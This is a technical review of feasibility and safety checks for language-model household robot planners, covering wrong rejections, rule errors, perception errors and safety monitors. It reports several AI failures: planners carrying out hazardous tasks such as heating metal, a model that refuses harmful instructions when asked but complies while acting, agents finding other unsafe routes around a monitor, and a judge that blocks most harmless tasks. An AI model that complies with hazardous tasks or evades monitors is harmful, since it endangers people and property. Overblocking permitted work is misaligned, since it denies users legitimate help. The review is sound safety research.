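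A mask can still be a poor way to choose among the plans it allows. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that dividing by the *Z* values raises the probability of some valid outputs far more than others. This happens when a masked model at a closed fridge grabs a nearby cup. The mask has not made "open fridge" less likely, but it has moved the probability of the blocked step, "grab milk", to "grab cup".

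Masking can also reduce variety without ruling out any valid output. An example in *The Parser Already Knows* uses the same binary-string grammar as Park and colleagues' test, but with a model that assigns every string the same probability. With the mask, the model produces 00000 half the time, although it is only one of 17 valid strings. Measured by entropy, which reflects how spread out a set of probabilities is, the output is only as varied as a choice among eight equally likely strings.

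### Which designs keep the range of plans

Checking reduces the quality and range of plans most in designs that choose each step separately and cannot go back. Matching to the nearest allowed step, filtering by feasibility, and an ordinary mask all commit the plan to a step that is possible now, even if the goal cannot be reached from there.

Re-prompting recovers more because the model can add a step that wasn't in its original plan, such as opening the fridge, to get past an obstacle. The range of plans then depends on what the model can generate in response to the error. Systems like CAPE also keep every step that has passed the check, so they can't undo an early step that was feasible but unhelpful.

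Look-ahead and search address that problem directly by evaluating a step by what can follow it, so "grab cup" loses its advantage over "open fridge". They can also extend the model's range by adding steps that it would hardly ever write by itself, as when Meta-Ctrl plugs in an appliance. But they need a formal goal, and they don't account for anything the user wanted that the goal leaves out.

None of these designs can recover a step that the rules wrongly forbid. One option is to let a check abstain when it is unsure. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which concerns software agents, separates exact checks, which never reject a valid action, from comparisons with an imperfect reference, which cause all the false alarms. Similarly, a household robot could refuse to grab a second object when a sensor shows that its only gripper is full, but allow a step when it isn't sure whether a container has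 a lid. *Look Before You Leap* accepts occasional wrong refusals because the agent can try again, which assumes that there is another way to do the task.

### How often checkers reject good plans

Meta-Ctrl's 17% is one of the few measurements of wrong rejections by a household checker, but it covers only reference plans, which are mostly conventional. A checker written with ordinary methods in mind would probably reject working plans more often when they are unusual, such as closing the fridge with an elbow.

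Work on other kinds of checker shows that wrong rejections can be common. *Verify2Act* (2026) tested planners on a small robot arm that moves colored blocks, with a learned critic to approve each plan. For one method, 95.0% of the plans that the robot carried out would have reached the goal if every movement had succeeded, but the critic had accepted only 61.8%. So roughly a third of the plans must have been correct but not accepted. The robot carried them out only because the system runs an unapproved plan after it has used up its attempts to replan. Both figures were 100% for another method in the same test, so using a critic doesn't always lead to wrong rejections.

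Some studies combine wrong rejections with other results in a single score, which hides how often they occur. *SafePlan* (2025), which checks robot programs before they run in AI2-THOR, subtracts the false positive rate from the rate at which the verifier flags faults. A checker that flags 90% of faults with a false positive rate of 40% therefore gets the same score as one that flags 50% and has no false positives, although the first would be far more restrictive.

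Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, treat wrong blocks and wrong approvals as separate errors. Before an agent changes anything on a computer, the system asks a vision-language model whether the action should run now, and blocks it if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using a separate group of test cases. A higher threshold means fewer wrong blocks and more wrong approvals. A rule-based household checker has no such threshold, but researchers could still report both error rates on a set of plans that includes unusual ones known to work.

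### How varied the surviving plans are

Data on variety are even scarcer. The usual comparison with human-written plans doesn't measure variety, because it scores a plan by its resemblance to one particular solution. In Huang and colleagues' study, the overlap between GPT-3's plans and human plans rose from 17.82% to 24.09% after matching, while the correctness of GPT-3's plans fell.

Research on classical planning has a better measure of variety. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) describes each plan by a few chosen features, which form the dimensions of a grid. The "behavior count" is the number of cells that a set of plans covers, given a limit on the number of plans and the cost of each. Two plans that differ only in wording, or in details outside the chosen features, fall into the same cell.

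Plans for bringing milk to the table might differ in which carton the robot takes, whether it clears the table before or after fetching the milk, and whether it closes the fridge immediately or on a second trip. Researchers could ask a model for 50 plans with a check and 50 without, discard those that fail in the simulator, and count the different combinations of these choices among the rest. If the check increased the number of working plans but reduced the number of combinations, it would make the model more reliable but less flexible.

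Such a test would need to control how freely the model samples, because an unchecked model can produce so little variety that a check would have almost none to remove. While collecting training data for Meta-Ctrl, Yidou-Weng and colleagues sampled 95,665 unconstrained plans for 70 BEHAVIOR prompts at a low temperature, which makes the model stick closely to its most likely choices. They obtained only 58 different action sequences, fewer than one per prompt. At a higher temperature, about 35% of the sequences were distinct.

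## Whether the rules and the recorded state match the world

A step check relies on the rules in the action model and the facts in the symbolic state, without examining the fridge itself. If either the rules or the facts are wrong, the check can approve a step that the robot can't carry out (a false pass) or reject one that would have worked (a false block).

| Where the error is | False pass | False block |
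|---|---|---|
| Action model | The rule for "grab" doesn't mention doors, so the robot reaches for milk behind a closed one | The rule for "put in" requires an open container, but a fruit bowl has nothing to open |
| Symbolic state | The list has the fridge as open, but the door has swung shut | The list has the fridge as closed, but someone left it open |

False passes are easier to discover than false blocks, because the action fails when the robot tries it. After a false block, the robot never tries the step, so nobody learns that it would have worked. Developers who add a precondition after every failed run will therefore tend to make the rules stricter, and they may not notice when the rules start to block workable steps.

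### How small error rates add up

If a check approves 98% of valid steps and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it approves every step of a valid ten-step plan is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. It therefore blocks at least one step in about 18% of such plans, and in about 33% of valid 20-step plans. To block only 1% of valid ten-step plans, the check could reject no more than about one valid step in a thousand.

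These numbers are realistic. Meta-Ctrl's rules for BEHAVIOR reject 17 of the 100 reference plans, each because of a single step. Li and colleagues count 1,460 steps in the 100 plans, so the rules wrongly block only about 1.2% of steps.

In practice, mistakes aren't independent, and the harm from a false block depends on its cause. A second camera reading may correct a mistake about the fridge door, but a wrong rule rejects the same step every time. If the task requires that step, the rule makes the task impossible, and the planner may not detect this. The language models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested rarely identified impossible tasks, even though they were told that some tasks might be impossible.

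A check's blocks also become less reliable as the planner improves. Suppose a check catches 90% of invalid steps and wrongly blocks 2% of valid ones. If 10% of the planner's steps are invalid, 83% of the blocks are correct, but if only 1% are invalid, 31% are. This may partly explain why SAGE's checker slightly lowered executability for the largest model in its VirtualHome test.

### Why no list of preconditions is complete

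John McCarthy described the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). However many conditions a rule lists for an action, somebody can always think of another. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible. McCarthy proposed reasoning by assuming that nothing prevents an action unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

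Household action models rest on the unstated assumption that an action will succeed if its listed preconditions hold. Li and colleagues' reference rules contain 99 preconditions for 33 VirtualHome actions and 84 for 30 BEHAVIOR actions, or about three per action. So few conditions can't cover every obstacle, such as a carton frozen to the shelf or a fridge with a child lock, so some false passes are unavoidable.

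Adding preconditions also makes the check more likely to block a sound plan, because the robot has to read each one and may get it wrong. If every step has three preconditions and the robot reads each fact correctly 98% of the time, a sound ten-step plan depends on 30 correct readings, and the check blocks it 45% of the time. The most useful preconditions are ones that often fail in practice and that the robot can observe reliably.

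The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), concerns effects. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, a programmer might have to write *mn* such statements, or 1,500 for 30 actions and 50 facts. The STRIPS rule makes these statements unnecessary, so the 30 BEHAVIOR actions need only 51 effects.

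The list of recorded facts misses any change that the rules leave out. If a robot carries a basket with a milk carton in it from the counter to the table, the list may still place the carton on the counter. The list also misses changes that anyone else makes to the room. If a person takes the milk out of the fridge, the rules for the robot's actions don't cover it, so in(milk, fridge) stays on the list until something checks it.

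### Rules from programmers, from experience and from the prompt

Bui and colleagues wrote the roughly 250 lines of SAGE's checker by hand. They describe this as a mechanical job of noting what each available action requires and changes. But short rules leave gaps. In the published summary, "Pick" requires that the robot has found something, but not that it has found the object it is about to pick up, so a robot that had located a potato could pass the check for picking up a fork. The list of open containers also starts out empty, so the check would reject putting a plate into a cabinet that was already open when the task began.

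SAGE followed its rules in 98.5% of its steps across 70 computer-generated houses that were new to it. Because the score is based on the checker's own rules, it is evidence that the planner follows those rules in unfamiliar houses, but it provides little evidence about whether the rules fit those houses.

A program can also learn rules from logged successes and failures. The basic idea is simple if the preconditions are a plain list of facts. Each precondition of an action *a* must have been true whenever the action succeeded, so

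pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*₁ ∩ *s*₂ ∩ … ∩ *s*ₖ,

where *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ are the states just before the successful attempts. The overlap may also include coincidences, such as the kitchen light having been on every time. A rule that kept the light as a precondition would cause false blocks until the program saw the action succeed in the dark. Failed attempts help to identify the facts that matter. However, no amount of data can produce a precondition that the symbolic state has no way to express. SAGE's state has no entry for weight, so a program using it couldn't learn that some objects are too heavy to lift.

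Bui and colleagues tested a learning program of this general kind. It recovered 14 of their 16 hand-written rules in the familiar AI2-THOR rooms and 13 of 16 in the unseen houses. The learned rules performed as well as the hand-written ones when used as a check. The program scored 0.89 on held-out ALFWorld data, but the paper's main text doesn't define this measure. If it is the share of steps judged correctly, the program would judge every step correctly in only about 31% of ten-step plans.

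The close agreement in AI2-THOR is encouraging because the learned rules come from the simulator's responses rather than a programmer's assumptions about kitchens. But a simulator reliably reports every failure, and a program can attempt impossible actions in it without consequence. To collect the same data, a physical robot would have to attempt impossible actions too, such as reaching for objects behind closed doors.

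The prompt is a third source of rules. It supplied 82% of preconditions in VirtualHome but only 24% in BEHAVIOR. Yidou-Weng and colleagues calculated these shares by looking up the preconditions of each action in the reference plans in the benchmark's definitions, then checking whether the prompt included the relevant fact about the relevant object. A VirtualHome prompt contains about 11 labels such as "grabbable" or "can open", while a BEHAVIOR prompt contains none.

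BEHAVIOR's public catalogue of objects supplied only some of the missing information. The reference plans mention 148 kinds of object, and the catalogue and the researchers' general rules assigned a useful property to 43 of them. Apples, books and candles are in the catalogue, but under categories with no relevant ability. Yidou-Weng and colleagues conclude that a larger set of general rules wouldn't help much, because the information still missing is the state of the objects in the particular task.

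### How well language models predict preconditions and effects

A developer could instead ask a language model to write the rules. When GPT-4 wrote them in PDDL, experts had to make many corrections. The Embodied Agent Interface tests the same ability on a larger scale. In its transition-modeling test, a model receives the names and parameters of the actions a task needs and writes their preconditions and effects.

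Li and colleagues score the answers in two ways. The first is an F1 score against rules written by human experts, calculated as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's conditions that the experts also listed and *R* is the share of the experts' conditions that the model also listed. The second is how often a classical planner can find a plan using the model's rules. The table gives both scores for some of the 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

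| Model | F1, VirtualHome | F1, BEHAVIOR | Plan found, VirtualHome | Plan found, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 48.0% | 69.5% | 72.4% | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 67.9% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 60.9% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.1% | 45.8% | 91.9% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.9% | 35.0% | 28.7% | 29.0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has one of the lower F1 scores on VirtualHome, yet the planner found the most plans using Gemini's rules. The test counts a plan as found whether or not it would run in the simulator. Leaving out preconditions makes planning easier, so a high planning score can mean that the rules are too permissive.

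The models also tended to list too many effects and too few preconditions for object states, such as open or switched on, and did the reverse for spatial relations, such as one object being next to another. In a step check, the errors within each category would mostly reinforce each other. For object states, an extra effect adds a false fact to the list and a missing precondition goes unchecked, so both lead to false passes. For spatial relations, the check would require facts that don't matter, while the effects that should have supplied them are missing, so it would produce false blocks.

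The F1 scores probably understate the models' knowledge. On relations such as holding an object, o1-preview scored 83.5% in BEHAVIOR but only 11.8% in VirtualHome. The model's knowledge of holding objects is unlikely to differ this much between simulators, so differences in how the annotators wrote their rules presumably explain part of the gap. The annotators' rules are also imperfect, since most of the plans that Fast Downward made with the benchmark's BEHAVIOR rules could not run.

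More recently, *Structured Self-Consistency* combined several sampled answers from small models, which raised the F1 score on VirtualHome from 6.18% to 42.10% for openPangu-7B and from 16.17% to 44.29% for Qwen2.5-7B. These scores are close to those of the best models of 2024. However, if the F1 scores come from the overall figures, the reported precision of 56% to 58% implies a recall of only about 35%. A checker with these rules would lack most of the conditions it needs, and more than 40% of those it had would be wrong.

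Transition modeling was also one of the four tasks in a NeurIPS 2025 competition, which the organizers review in their *EAI Report*. Yidou-Weng and colleagues ran nine recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on the benchmark but tested only planning, so it remains unclear how well the strongest models of 2026 would write household rules.

Missing effects affect the planner as well as the check. *CausGround* (2026) describes a household planner that receives information about preconditions and effects. With Qwen3.5-9B, it completed 10.7% of VirtualHome tasks without this information, 36.0% with only the preconditions, 38.7% with only the effects, and 44.0% with both. Either kind of information alone more than tripled the success rate, and the difference between the two was small.

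### What the robot believes about the room

In a simulator, a checker can often read the symbolic state directly from the program. A robot has to build it from camera images.

Albinhassan and colleagues guard against recording false facts by using a vision-language model only to suggest facts, such as that an apple is in the fridge. A separate program adds an object's location to the state only after the object has been seen from several viewpoints or an interaction with it has succeeded, such as picking it up and putting it back. A suggestion without such support can still prompt another look.

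Errors in building the state were still the main cause of failure. Averaged over the three model sizes, they caused failures on about 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. Given the system's success rates, this accounts for all of its failures in VirtualHome and about four fifths of those in ALFWorld. Typically, the model overlooked a small object, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop, so the planner could not use it. These rates would probably be higher in an occupied home, where people move things and no simulator reports whether each action worked.

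Yidou-Weng and colleagues used a physical xArm7, a robot arm mounted at a table, to measure what happens after planning. They ran three tasks 20 times each, and counted a run as a success at each stage only if it had passed the previous one.

| Task | Valid plan | Objects located | Task carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a donut in a canister | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| Pick up a block from under another object | 20 | 19 | 18 |
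| Stack dishes by size | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 60 | 56 | 51 |

With the constraints, all 60 plans were valid, meaning that they satisfied the rules in the state the robot had recorded. Without constraints, Llama 3 8B produced only three valid plans out of 60. Nine of the constrained runs still failed, four in perception and five in carrying out the movements. The three measured tasks involved only picking things up and placing them. The researchers demonstrated tasks with doors and drawers on the same arm, but didn't report success rates for them.

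Developers may leave out checks entirely when they can't be sure of the state. Singh and colleagues did this when they ran ProgPrompt on a physical arm without its assertions. With the assertions in place, if the object detector had missed an object in the gripper, the program would have tried to fix a problem that didn't exist.

### Comparing predicted effects with observed ones

A robot can correct its list by testing, after each action, whether the predicted effects occurred. If the gripper has closed completely after "grab milk", it is empty and the grasp has failed. The program should then remove holding(milk) from the list, restore in(milk, fridge) and hand-empty, and try again.

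*Inner Monologue* (2022), from researchers at Google, adds this kind of feedback to a language model's prompt. After each action, the prompt can include whether the action succeeded and a description of the scene, which the model uses to choose the next step. The model has to interpret the feedback itself, since no rules specify which facts a failed action leaves unchanged. Singh and colleagues note that *Inner Monologue*'s planners still proposed actions with objects that weren't in the scene.

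A robot that checks for failures only at the end of an action may detect them late. If it is carrying milk to a table and the milk slips out of its gripper halfway there, it will finish the walk before it detects the loss. In *DoReMi* (2023), Guo and colleagues have the language model write conditions that should remain true during each step, such as the milk staying in the gripper. A vision-language model keeps checking these conditions while the robot moves, and the system replans as soon as one fails.

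Albinhassan and colleagues' 2026 system adds an action's effects to the symbolic state only after the simulator reports success. If opening the fridge fails during exploration, the symbolic state still records the fridge as closed. This prevents one false fact from making a series of later precondition checks pass when they should fail. It doesn't help with facts that were true when recorded but have since become false, because it updates only what the robot's own action was supposed to change. If the robot leaves the fridge open and the door swings shut behind it, no later effect will correct the symbolic state, so the robot has to look at the door again before it reaches inside.

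Observing the environment again before each action can also replace some checks of effects. Suh and colleagues, who work on agents that operate computers, argue that if an action fails to have its intended effect, checking the next action's preconditions will catch the problem one step later. No action follows the last one, so they check its outcome separately.

In a kitchen, the delay can be longer than one step. If "grab milk" fails and the next step is to walk to the table, the precondition check still passes, because walking doesn't require holding the milk. The failure is detected only when the robot tries to put the milk down. Suh and colleagues' checker might detect it sooner, because it also receives the task and the steps completed so far. But a household robot would do better to check a grasp immediately, since the gripper's sensors make this easy.

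### Checking preconditions from an image

The checker of Suh and colleagues needs no list of facts. Its vision-language model receives the task, the proposed action, an explanation of its purpose, the actions completed so far and the current state of the screen. From the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" (run the action now) and "no", the system calculates

*p*_no = *P*(no) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no)).

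It blocks the action if *p*_no is at least *θ*, a fixed threshold. To choose *θ*, the researchers let the checker record its probabilities without blocking anything. They then count how many successful runs each possible threshold would have interrupted. If a developer is willing to interrupt a share *ε* of successful runs, the best choice is

*θ** = min{*θ* : wrong-block rate at *θ* ≤ *ε*}.

The lowest threshold within the limit is best because it catches the most errors. Suh and colleagues consider a wrong block worse than a wrong pass as long as separate safeguards exist, because people who automate a routine task expect it to run without interruption.

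The researchers compared two models as checkers, both with the threshold *θ* set to 0.78. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs, while Qwen3.8-27B interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0%. To test for wrong passes, the researchers changed the computer's starting state, which produced 24 actions that the checker should have blocked. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B let 17 of them through, and Qwen3.8-27B let through six. Part of the difference may come from the shared threshold, since 0.78 needn't mean the same thing for both models.

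The study counts wrong blocks per run and wrong passes per action, so the two error rates have different units. The programs have roughly six checked actions each. If errors were independent, interrupting 8.4% of runs would mean blocking about 1.4% of valid actions, and interrupting 25.0% would mean blocking about 4.4%. The 2% in the ten-step example falls between these two rates.

The test probably overstates how well the checker would work in ordinary use. In one set of programs, 99.9% of the checked actions had no useful explanation, so the researchers had another model write one for each. They also added instructions about mistakes the checker had missed when the starting state was changed, and they measured wrong passes in that same kind of situation.

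A household version could check whether a camera image shows an open fridge, much as Chen and colleagues' ADAPT system checks whether an object is ready to use. It would detect a door that had swung shut, which a check based on an old list would miss. It would also be slower, since Suh and colleagues' checker takes about 1.5 seconds per action and SAGE's rules take a tiny fraction of a millisecond per plan. A developer could use the rules for every step and add the camera check where the relevant facts are likely to have changed. The camera can't show the milk while the fridge is closed, so for objects that are out of sight, the robot still depends on what it recorded earlier.

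## Whether a feasible plan is also a safe one

Even with correct rules and an accurate record of the room, a step check shows only that the robot can carry out the plan. Some researchers present such checks as a way to prevent harm. How well the checks do this depends on how many dangerous steps are also impossible for the robot to perform.

### The case for preconditions as a safety layer

Bui and colleagues call SAGE's checker a safety layer. If a planner tries to put a plate into a closed cabinet, the checker blocks the command before it reaches the motors. Without the checker, the system would discover the mistake only after the arm had moved. Unlike a language model acting as a safety judge, the checker always gives the same plan the same verdict, and a developer can read its rules in advance and look up which one blocked a step. It is also fast enough to run before every movement.

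Some impossible steps are dangerous, since a robot arm that swings into a cabinet door can break a plate. But Bui and colleagues call any step that violates a precondition "unsafe". This includes trying to pick up a potato before locating it, which would rarely hurt anyone. Only some of the errors their checker blocked would therefore have caused accidents.

### Heating a metal dish

Many harmful plans violate no precondition. For example, someone might ask a robot to heat a metal dish when the robot is standing at a closed microwave with its hand free and the dish within reach on the counter.

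| Step | Preconditions | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| open microwave | near(microwave), closed(microwave), hand-empty | open(microwave) |
| grab dish | on(dish, counter), hand-empty | holding(dish) |
| put dish in microwave | near(microwave), open(microwave), holding(dish) | in(dish, microwave) |
| close microwave | near(microwave), open(microwave), hand-empty | closed(microwave) |
| switch on microwave | near(microwave), closed(microwave) | running(microwave) |

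Each step's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it, so the check approves the plan. A validator that also tests the goal would approve it too, because the dish ends up in a running microwave. The microwave may then spark or catch fire.

Repairing a dangerous plan can cause harm that its failure would have prevented. If the model had forgotten to open the microwave, the plan would have failed harmlessly. But a step check would report the closed door, the model would add the missing step, and the plan would run.

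### Safety rules as extra preconditions

A developer can add a condition to the rule for switching on the microwave:

¬∃*x* [in(*x*, microwave) ∧ metal(*x*)]

This means there must be no metal inside. The first four steps still pass, but the last one fails, and the model receives the reason. It can then revise the plan to take the dish out and move the food to a ceramic bowl.

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, call such conditions guards. Their system, SafeGate, combines guards with two other kinds of rule in a "safety contract". It simulates the plan's states *s*₀, …, *s*_L and tests three things:

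- each guard holds in the state just before the action it applies to
- each invariant, such as "no cloth lies on a lit burner", holds in every state
- no abort condition, a description of danger that should stop the robot at once, ever becomes true

One invariant, such as "there is never cloth on a lit burner", can replace several guards. With guards alone, a developer would need one for switching on the burner and another for putting down the cloth.

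Safety checks also require facts that feasibility checks can ignore. A gripper may lift a metal dish as easily as a ceramic one, so an ordinary action model does not need to record the material. SAGE's symbolic state does not include it. Obi and colleagues' system tracks whether objects are hot, sharp or sealed and how close people are, and it can get any of these additional facts wrong.

Checking a plan for safety also requires identifying the possible hazards. In SafeGate, a language model lists them, and the system matches them to rule templates that people wrote using ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. If no template fits, the system asks the user to create one before it proceeds.

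### Rules over whole sequences

Other hazards depend on what happened earlier or on what the robot fails to do later. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such requirements. As *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains, it adds operators to ordinary logic, including G for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "in the next step". The rule that the robot never leaves the kitchen with the stove on becomes

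G(away → off(stove)).

Ordinary preconditions would let the robot walk to the hall with the stove on, because walking doesn't require the stove to be off. A developer could add off(stove) as a precondition to every action that takes the robot out of the kitchen, but might miss one, whereas the temporal rule covers all of them.

A deadline is harder to express as a precondition. In one task from *SafeAgentBench*, a benchmark of hazardous household tasks, a robot has to cook a potato on a burner and then water a houseplant, and it must turn the burner off within two steps of turning it on. In LTL, the deadline is

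G(turn-on → X(turn-off ∨ X turn-off)).

Suppose the plan is to turn on the burner, pick up a cup, fill it, water the plant, put down the cup and turn off the burner. Every step is applicable, but the plan misses the deadline for turning off the burner at step three. The symbolic state before steps two and three lists the burner as on but doesn't record for how long, so a test against the current state can't detect the missed deadline. The plan also passes a test of the final state, because the burner is off by then. Quartey (2026) makes the same point about goals in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, where reaching a sofa while avoiding part of the room is a different requirement from ending up at the sofa.

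If a plan never turns the burner off, checking each step separately will not reveal the fault, because the fault is a missing step. A program can detect it by checking the complete plan against the rule G(on(burner) → F off(burner)), which requires that whenever the burner is on, it is eventually off.

A step check can enforce the two-step limit if the developer adds a counter to the symbolic state. Programs that convert temporal rules into finite automata do this systematically, because the automaton's state records the relevant history. But a counter by itself only blocks actions that would break the limit, and the robot must still take the action that satisfies it.

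*SafeMind* (2025) divides safety rules into facts that must hold at every step, actions that must come in a certain order, and actions that must happen within a time window. Its example of an ordering rule is releasing the pressure in a pressure cooker before opening it.

Writing these rules can introduce errors. *SENTINEL* (2025) has a language model translate household safety requirements into LTL, using a list of ten object states such as open, on and dirty. None describes material or temperature, so a rule about metal in a microwave would have to name the metal objects. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a plan can satisfy a formula and still miss what the user meant by "safe". For example, a rule that mentions only the stove doesn't cover a portable hot plate.

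### Checking before, during and after execution

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, distinguishes three times when a system can verify a plan. Before execution, it can examine the plan and reject it while nothing irreversible has happened, but the plan must already be complete. During execution, it can check each action just before the agent takes it, or look a few steps ahead. This works for agents that decide as they go, but the system can't check actions the agent hasn't yet chosen. After execution, it can examine everything that happened, which helps developers find faults but comes too late to prevent harm.

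A check of the complete plan would reject it before the robot turned on the burner, but a monitor that intervenes at step three acts when the burner is already on. SafeGate's monitor halts the robot after a violation and rejects every later action, presumably including turning the burner off. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) describes a similar problem. A robot is carrying a hot pan when a child approaches, and a rule about hot objects near children makes it freeze with the pan in its hand. Slowing down and putting the pan somewhere farther away would be safer.

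Blocking actions can also leave the task undone. Dantas and colleagues report a study of software agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by verifying a plan in advance, monitoring each action, and using the plan to suggest another route when the monitor blocks an action. On 207 software tasks, agents using this method broke none of the formal rules and succeeded on average 1.7 times as often as agents using the best alternatives. A software agent can often abandon a blocked action without consequence, but a robot that stops partway through a task may create a hazard, for example if it is holding a hot pan.

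### How planners handle hazardous requests

Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAgentBench*, built the benchmark in AI2-THOR. Its latest version has 750 tasks, of which 450 are hazardous and 300 are harmless counterparts. The hazards fall into ten categories, five of harm to people and five of damage to property. There are three types of task:

- 600 detailed tasks, half of them hazardous, such as "Break the Vase"
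- 100 abstract tasks, each worded in four ways, from "Causing harm to property" to putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on
- 50 long tasks with a safety requirement, such as the one with the burner

With GPT-4, the most cautious of the nine planners tested refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks, and six refused none. Depending on the planner, the simulator reached the harmful outcome in 16% to 60% of these tasks. ProgPrompt, whose plans contain assertions about preconditions, refused 7% and reached the harmful outcome in 51%. The benchmark's controller also checks that each step is feasible before carrying it out, for example that an object is within reach. These harms therefore occurred despite a feasibility check, which is direct evidence that a feasible plan can be unsafe.

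A planner can also avoid causing harm because it plans badly. Yin and colleagues estimated how often this happened by comparing each planner's success on hazardous tasks with its success on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. For every planner, poor planning prevented more harm than refusals and deliberate failures did. Improving planning without adding caution, as a precondition check does, would therefore make these systems more dangerous.

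Refusal rates also depended on how abstractly the request was worded. ReAct, a planner that reasons before each action, refused 48% of the most abstract requests but only 19% of the most concrete ones. The danger is explicit in an abstract request to cause harm but not in a concrete list of ordinary kitchen actions.

*HomeGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap on another household benchmark, IS-Bench. A planner using Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking completed 61.36% of the tasks, but only 29.54% both successfully and safely. With warnings from a separate hazard detector, the figures rose to 73.91% and 45.65%. The share of completed tasks that were done safely rose from 48% to 62%.

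### Enforcing safety rules on a robot's plan

*RoboSafe* (2025) adds both kinds of safety rule to existing planners. Before each action, a vision-language model examines the scene, retrieves similar past cases and writes conditions as short pieces of code. A Python program runs the code and blocks the action if it detects a hazard, such as a fork in the microwave. The system also derives rules about the order and deadlines of actions from the instruction. If the robot is about to break one, the system inserts the missing action, such as turning off the stove, and resumes the plan.

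The researchers tested the system on *SafeAgentBench* with three planners using GPT-4o. They compared it with ThinkSafe, a language model that judges each action, and AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules written by people. The table gives averages over the three planners.

| Safeguard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks carried out | Long tasks with a safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
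| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| *RoboSafe* | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

ThinkSafe prevented most of the harm, but it also blocked most of the harmless tasks. RoboSafe prevented slightly more harm, and it lowered performance on harmless tasks by about seven percentage points. AgentSpec's fixed rules rarely interfered with harmless tasks but missed most hazards. That result depends on which rules people wrote, so a better set might catch more.

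*RoboSafe* started with eight example cases from the same benchmark, which probably helped it. It correctly refused 90% of hazardous tasks, while GuardAgent, another safeguard given eight examples, refused only 33%, so the examples can't explain the whole advantage. *RoboSafe*'s weakest result was on long tasks, where almost two thirds of the plans were still unsafe or incomplete. Its design also loses part of what Bui and colleagues value in a rule-based check, because although a developer can read each rule, a model writes it during the task and may write a different one next time.

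### Whether current models recognize the danger

Newer models have long since surpassed the ones used in these tests, but the problem remains. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a small robot arm and was told to put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter, and unlabelled vitamins in a children's snack bowl. It attempted the task in all 15 trials, without ever refusing, and completed it in four. The other attempts failed because of trouble handling the objects. The control program let the model give up only on goals that "cannot be achieved" and had no equivalent option for harmful ones.

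Grover then showed the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. The model declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. It could evidently recognize the hazards, but while acting it mentioned the harm in only three of 464 calls. The test is small, and the question itself invites a safety judgment. Grover didn't test whether a reminder in the control prompt would work as well.

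Obi and colleagues' SafeGate also screens requests before planning begins. It accepted none of 100 unsafe commands and 92.8% of 83 safe ones. GPT-4o, when asked directly, also accepted no unsafe commands, but only 51.8% of the safe ones. This test covered only the screening, not the guards and invariants.

Screening works best when the instruction reveals the danger, as "put the knife in the toy basket" does. "Cook a potato and water the plant" is a reasonable request that becomes hazardous only if the robot leaves the burner on. A safety question asked once, before the robot moves, would probably miss this. The robot would need a rule about the burner or a safety question repeated during the task, which Grover has not yet tested.
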